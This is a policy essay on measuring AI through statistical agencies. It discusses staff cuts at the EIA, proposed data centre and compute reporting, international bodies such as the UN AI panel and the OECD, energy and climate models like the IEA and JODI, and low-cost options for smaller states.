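The American Statistical Association judged in 2024 that the EIA had the strongest legal protection of its professional autonomy among the 13 main US statistical agencies. The next year, the EIA lost about a third of its staff. Its budget request shows full-time posts falling 30%, from 353 in fiscal 2025 to 246 in fiscal 2026, and the association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025) puts the loss at 35% since fiscal 2024.

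Congress kept the agency's budget at $135 million during this time. Planned spending on salaries fell by $7 million between 2025 and 2026, while spending on outside support services rose by about the same amount. A guaranteed budget would therefore not have prevented the loss of staff.

The EIA ended its annual report on solar panel shipments, removed the monthly version from its schedule and published a yearly uranium report three months late. The association also thought that staff losses were probably why the agency did not publish the 2025 edition of its international outlook. Some cuts may not have been mistakes, since the EIA argued that the annual solar survey was no longer worth the burden on companies. But energy analysts could no longer count on every series continuing. The 1977 law guards against people changing numbers or blocking reports, and these losses happened without either.

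The Bureau of Labor Statistics faced more direct pressure. On 1 August 2025 President Trump dismissed its head, Erika McEntarfer, hours after the bureau cut its estimates of job growth in May and June by a combined 258,000. Trump said the figures were rigged but offered no evidence. Such revisions are normal, because some employers answer its survey late and the bureau updates its estimates when they do.

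McEntarfer had more than two years left of a four-year term. The head of the EIA can publish a forecast without permission but has no fixed term, so the president can fire the administrator for publishing it.

An AI agency would probably have to revise its figures more often than the labour bureau does. For example, Epoch AI's count of notable models for 2024 rose by more than half in a year. A director who feared being fired over a revision might wait to publish a figure until it was nearly certain, and by then it would be out of date. The law could make this less likely by requiring the agency to publish revisions on a fixed schedule and state in advance how large they usually are.

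Abbey, who took over the EIA in September 2025, thinks the agency had become less relevant because it was too preoccupied with protecting its independence, though Abbey also called that independence "absolutely important" in a speech (Bikales, 2025, *EIA to launch minerals, data center surveys in modernization push*). The data centre pilots began six months after Abbey arrived, which suggests that new leadership can redirect even a shrinking agency quickly. But a president who wants only certain subjects measured could exploit the same flexibility.

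Outside groups are safer from this kind of pressure. A president can't dismiss the director of Epoch AI, although its main donor could stop funding it.

### Designs for an AI statistics office

Whittlestone and Clark's 2021 plan resembles a statistical office in some ways, but it relies on public information, whereas the EIA's main advantage is that it can require private companies to provide data. More recent proposals would build on existing agencies.

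In June 2026 Maksimov proposed that Congress make data centres report their electricity use to the EIA in a standard format. The centres would give separate figures for computing equipment, cooling and power delivery, and would divide AI work into training and inference (running a trained model). Maksimov points out that estimates of the electricity used by a single chatbot query range from 0.24 to 3 watt-hours.

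Data on the split between training and inference would be especially valuable because power records don't show it clearly. It would also be the hardest data to get right, because the EIA would have to decide whether reinforcement learning counts as training or inference, then give every company the same definition.

A bill introduced on 29 October, the Data Center Oversight Act, would go further in making data public. *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water use* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Representative Eugene Vindman wants the EIA to collect and publish details of existing and proposed data centres, including their owners and their energy and water use. Companies that failed to report or gave misleading answers could be fined up to $1 million a day.

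The bill is meant to serve people who live near data centres. Its questions include whether a site is within 1,000 feet of a school and whether its owner has signed secrecy agreements with public officials. The bill's published summary does not mention chips or training runs. Even so, a public list of owners and power use would save outside groups a lot of work with satellite images and permits. The current Congress ends on 3 January, so Vindman or someone else would have to reintroduce the bill.

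Other plans focus on employment. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a research hub in the Department of Labor and for the statistical agencies to study AI's effects on workers using data they already collect. In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would make large companies file quarterly reports on layoffs caused by AI. Companies would have to decide which job losses AI had caused, and their answers might depend on whether they wanted to impress investors or feared bad publicity.

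Dividing the work between existing agencies would be cheaper than creating a new one. The Census Bureau already surveys businesses about AI and could send developers a short compulsory form on compute and spending. The EIA could ask data centres how many AI chips of each model they have. It could then publish a national total in H100-equivalents whenever doing so would not reveal an individual company's data, giving officials a figure to compare with Epoch AI's. The agencies would need to combine the answers they collect, because a chip owned by one company may be training another company's model, and sharing those answers for statistical purposes would require a law or an agreement.

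The data centre survey is an early chance to try this. The EIA has not yet settled the content of Form EIA-872, and anyone can ask it before 26 January to add a question about AI chips.

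## What can states without their own capacity do?

A question about AI chips on Form EIA-872 would cover only data centres in the United States. Most other countries have few large AI sites to survey and no frontier developer to question. Such a country could pass a reporting law, but a company with no staff or equipment there could ignore it. Developers also have little reason to give a small country early access to their models.

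University of Oxford researchers examined nine providers' public cloud services in 2025 and found AI chips in only 33 countries, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. In nine of those countries, the chips were suitable only for running models, not training them. Brazil was the only one of the 33 in South America, and South Africa the only one in Africa.

Counting locations makes AI compute look more evenly spread than it is. The United States had 26 of the 132 cloud regions with AI chips, or 20%, but Epoch AI puts the US share of AI compute at 72%. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) used Epoch AI's data to report that China had three of the 60 largest sites. That count may be too low because Epoch AI's satellite tracking of China has gaps.

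Countries that do host data centres may not control them. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, gathered public information on 775 existing and planned projects outside the United States. American companies operated only 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of the investment. The researchers could not identify an operator for another 36% of the investment. If those projects are left out, the American share is

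48 / (100 − 36) = 75%

When an American company runs a data center in another country, both governments can claim legal authority over it, the host because the site is on its territory and the United States because the company is American. The host can ask the operator how many chips it has and how much power they use, since the operator needs local permits and a grid connection. How the host can use the answers depends on the type of chip. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins, distinguishes countries that host chips suited to training from those whose chips are suited mainly to running models. Countries in the second group have more influence over how companies use AI than over how they develop it.

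### What international bodies already do

Four international efforts already inform governments about AI, and none can compel a developer to answer a question.

| | Who takes part | Known funding | Output so far | Does it gather new data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of government AI institutes | Nine countries and the EU | Over $11 million pledged in 2024 for research on AI-generated content | At least three joint tests and a guidance document | Sometimes, through joint tests |
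| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, amounts not given | Preliminary report in July 2026 | No |
| International AI Safety Report | About 100 experts, with the backing of 30 countries | Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat | Reports in 2025 and 2026, plus shorter updates | No |
| OECD | 38 mostly rich countries | Part of the OECD's wider work | Map of cloud sites with AI chips, trial version of capability scales | Yes for compute, no for capability |

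The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in San Francisco in November 2024. Its mission statement (2024) lists Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States, but not China, India or any Latin American country. According to the UK government, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, and Britain became its coordinator.

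In the first joint test, in 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes examined Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The second covered Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages, including Swahili and Telugu. A third, in 2025, looked at how AI agents handle cyber tasks, fraud and sensitive information. The main purpose was to compare testing methods, because small differences in settings can change a score. Anyone can download the models used in the first two tests, so a country outside the network could have run similar tests. Joining the network doesn't give a country early access to frontier models.

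The network has since turned to guidance. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), members met in Seoul this year and completed their first best-practice document, which covers how to choose benchmarks, get the best performance out of a model and make results comparable. France's institute wrote a separate paper for evaluators with limited resources. It recommends first deciding who will use a result and what would change that user's decision, then running cheap tests and testing further only if these find something. This approach suits a country that can afford only a few testers.

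The UN's panel has a wider membership. The General Assembly approved it in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and China and Russia in favour, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). Its 40 members, including two Americans and two Chinese, serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They assess existing research on civilian AI but don't test models or collect data from companies.

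The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) held its first meeting in March and published a preliminary report on 1 July. It worked quickly partly because its members had to agree only on the broad findings and governments did not have to approve the text. A full report is due in 2027, and the panel plans shorter briefs on urgent subjects.

Much of the panel's evidence on AI progress comes from the same outside groups that national governments use. The panel adapts a benchmark chart from Epoch AI and cites METR's time horizons. It puts the United States' share of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters at 75% and China's at 15%, which matches what Epoch AI published for May 2025. The source is probably the same incomplete dataset that the White House used for its 74% figure. The panel's executive summary leaves out the word "known", so a minister who reads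 only the summary would miss the main limitation.

The panel also counts 59 notable American models for 2025, compared with 50 in the AI Index. Both numbers probably come from Epoch AI's database, in which case late additions would explain the difference. A government should therefore not treat the panel's numbers as an independent source. The panel is more useful for judging which findings are solid. For example, it says current research doesn't support a clear conclusion about AI's effect on jobs.

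The *International AI Safety Report* is also a review, but concentrates on the risks of general-purpose AI. Thirty countries commissioned it at a British summit in 2023, and 96 experts published the first edition in January 2025. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads it and co-chairs the UN panel, whose report cites it repeatedly. Agreement between the two reports is therefore only weak confirmation.

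The OECD gathers new data on compute. Its paper *The geography of AI compute* describes a 2023 pilot in which researchers used cloud companies' public information to find 187 cloud regions in 39 economies. Only 13 OECD members hosted chips suitable for training advanced models. The OECD has since automated the work with software that queries seven companies' customer-facing systems and records which chips are available at each location. This needs no special permission, so any government could repeat it.

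However, the software can't count the chips at each location, so one with eight H100s gets the same grade as one with 100,000. The top grade also covers Nvidia's A100, from 2020, and its B200, which is about seven times as fast. The data leave out sites that companies build for their own use, where much frontier training takes place. A government could use the OECD's map to find out whether local firms can rent AI chips nearby, but not to compare countries' total compute.

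The OECD's capability indicators, released in a trial version in June 2025, rate AI on five-level scales in nine areas, including creativity, social interaction and robot intelligence. The OECD's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities* sets out two priorities for 2026: updating the ratings from public evidence and linking them to job tasks. The scales could help a labour ministry think about training, but they are too coarse to show how much models have improved in six months. The evidence is also thin in some areas, including social reasoning and physical dexterity, according to CADE's *OECD releases framework to evaluate AI capabilities against human skills*.

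### Three models from energy and climate

Oil-importing countries founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) in 1974, after the Arab embargo. Its founding treaty requires members to make oil companies in their jurisdiction report information on subjects such as production, stocks and prices, and to share that information with the agency. The IEA combines the figures using common definitions and publishes regular statistics.

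A treaty like this would suit compute, because governments can count chips and measure power. But it would work only if the countries with the most compute joined. In 1974 the United States was a large importer and wanted other countries' data. In AI it holds most of the resource itself, so it has less to gain. If every country except the United States and China joined, Epoch AI's figures suggest that the members would host only

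100% − 72% − 10% = 18%

of the world's AI compute.

The members could learn much more by tracking chip production. The UN panel points out that the Dutch company ASML and Taiwan's TSMC each have at least 80% of the world market for their step in the supply chain. South Korean companies produce much of the high-bandwidth memory. Barnett considers new chips considerably easier to track than chips already sold. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could therefore estimate the world's output of AI chips from their own companies' records, without American or Chinese help. They would know much less about where the chips ended up, and the United States might press them not to publish their estimates.

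The Joint Organisations Data Initiative (JODI) relies on countries to report their oil data voluntarily. Six international organisations, including both the IEA and the exporters' group OPEC, started it in 2001, when governments blamed poor data for some of the swings in oil prices. Around 100 countries now fill in a short monthly questionnaire on production, trade, stocks and demand. JODI publishes the answers by country and colour-codes them by how reliable they seem. Some countries report late or leave gaps, and nobody can force them to correct a mistake.

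A voluntary exchange of compute data, modelled on JODI, would be the easiest of the three to start. It could collect a few figures every three months, such as the value of imported AI servers and the power capacity of data centres above 1 megawatt. Officials could get most of these from customs and utility records, even in a country with no AI specialists. JODI also offers a way to include Taiwan, which is not a UN member but reports its oil data through APEC, a forum of Pacific economies.

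Hundreds of scientists assess published work for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which does no research or monitoring of its own. Governments then approve the summary line by line, which makes it hard for them to dismiss the conclusions later. But a full cycle takes five to seven years, which is far too slow for AI. The UN panel on AI has shown that scientists can work much faster if governments don't negotiate the wording.

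Reviews of this kind are well suited to assessing AI capability, because test results often conflict and officials need help interpreting them. The reviews still depend on someone running the tests, which the network of institutes could do using the same settings in each country. The UN panel could then weigh the results alongside other evidence.

Climate science also offers a method for comparing forecasts. Modelling groups run the same scenarios, so reviewers can tell whether two projections differ because of the models or because of the assumptions. AI forecasters could likewise agree on a starting figure for compute and on definitions of terms such as "automated coder". The UN panel could then publish the range of their forecasts without endorsing any of them.

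The IPCC writes the rules that countries use to count their greenhouse gas emissions. Similar rules would help with counting AI compute. For example, they could settle whether a model's training compute includes the FLOP used to generate synthetic data. Without such rules, an international exchange would be adding up figures that measure different things.

### Why governments might not share

Secrecy laws restrict what governments can share about individual companies, and military data are even harder to obtain. Barnett warns that states may refuse to include military data centres in tracking, and that even an honest government would struggle to convince a rival that it had no hidden chips. This is a serious problem for a treaty that limits AI development, because one hidden site could break it, but a statistical exchange can tolerate some missing sites as long as its reports disclose the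 gaps.

Rivalry between the United States and China affects every option. The United States belongs to the network of institutes, which does not include China, and it voted against the UN panel, which China supported. Neither body receives compute data from both governments. Outside groups can provide some of this information because they don't need either government's permission. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a November 2026 estimate that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

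Smaller states also depend on decisions made in the countries that host the developers. When the US safety institute stopped publishing its evaluations in 2026, other governments lost a source of information and had no say in the decision. An international body that relied on a few national institutes for test results could lose access to those results in the same way.

### The options for a smaller state

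The cheapest option is to keep using free public datasets. Epoch AI publishes all its data under a licence that lets anyone copy and adapt them with credit. It can't withdraw this permission for copies people already have, so a government that saved the data regularly could keep using its copies if Epoch AI closed. Coverage is also improving. Liang put the coverage of Epoch AI's data centre tracker at about 27% of global AI compute in July 2026, and by September the tracker covered 86 sites and an estimated 44%.

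One or two analysts could follow these datasets and brief ministers. They should also check the entries for their own country, since the database missed three of South Korea's eight notable models. Local officials can read permits and news reports that an American research group might never find. Sending in corrections takes little effort and improves the data for everyone. But free data can't show what unreleased models can do.

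A bilateral agreement might help a state without its own capacity. A country with a well-equipped institute could train a partner's staff or warn its government about a dangerous capability before a model's release. The EU's AI Act already allows such exchanges. But the smaller partner would see only what the larger one chose to share. Developers that voluntarily let the British institute test their models might also object if it gave the results to other governments.

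A regional institute would cost more but give its members some control over what it measured. The EU AI Office is the most powerful example. The EU's 27 member states share its staff, a single AI law and the leverage of a large market. A group of African or Latin American countries would have less leverage, but it could still test released models. If its institute cost $12 million a year, about what Epoch AI spends, ten countries would pay $1.2 million each.

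Such an institute could measure things that richer countries neglect. The UN panel reports that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English. It also cites machine translation errors involving Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. In one, "intravenous antibiotics" became "intravenous insecticides". To find mistakes like this, testers need fluent speakers and people who know how local clinics use AI, but they don't need an unreleased model or the power to compel a developer.
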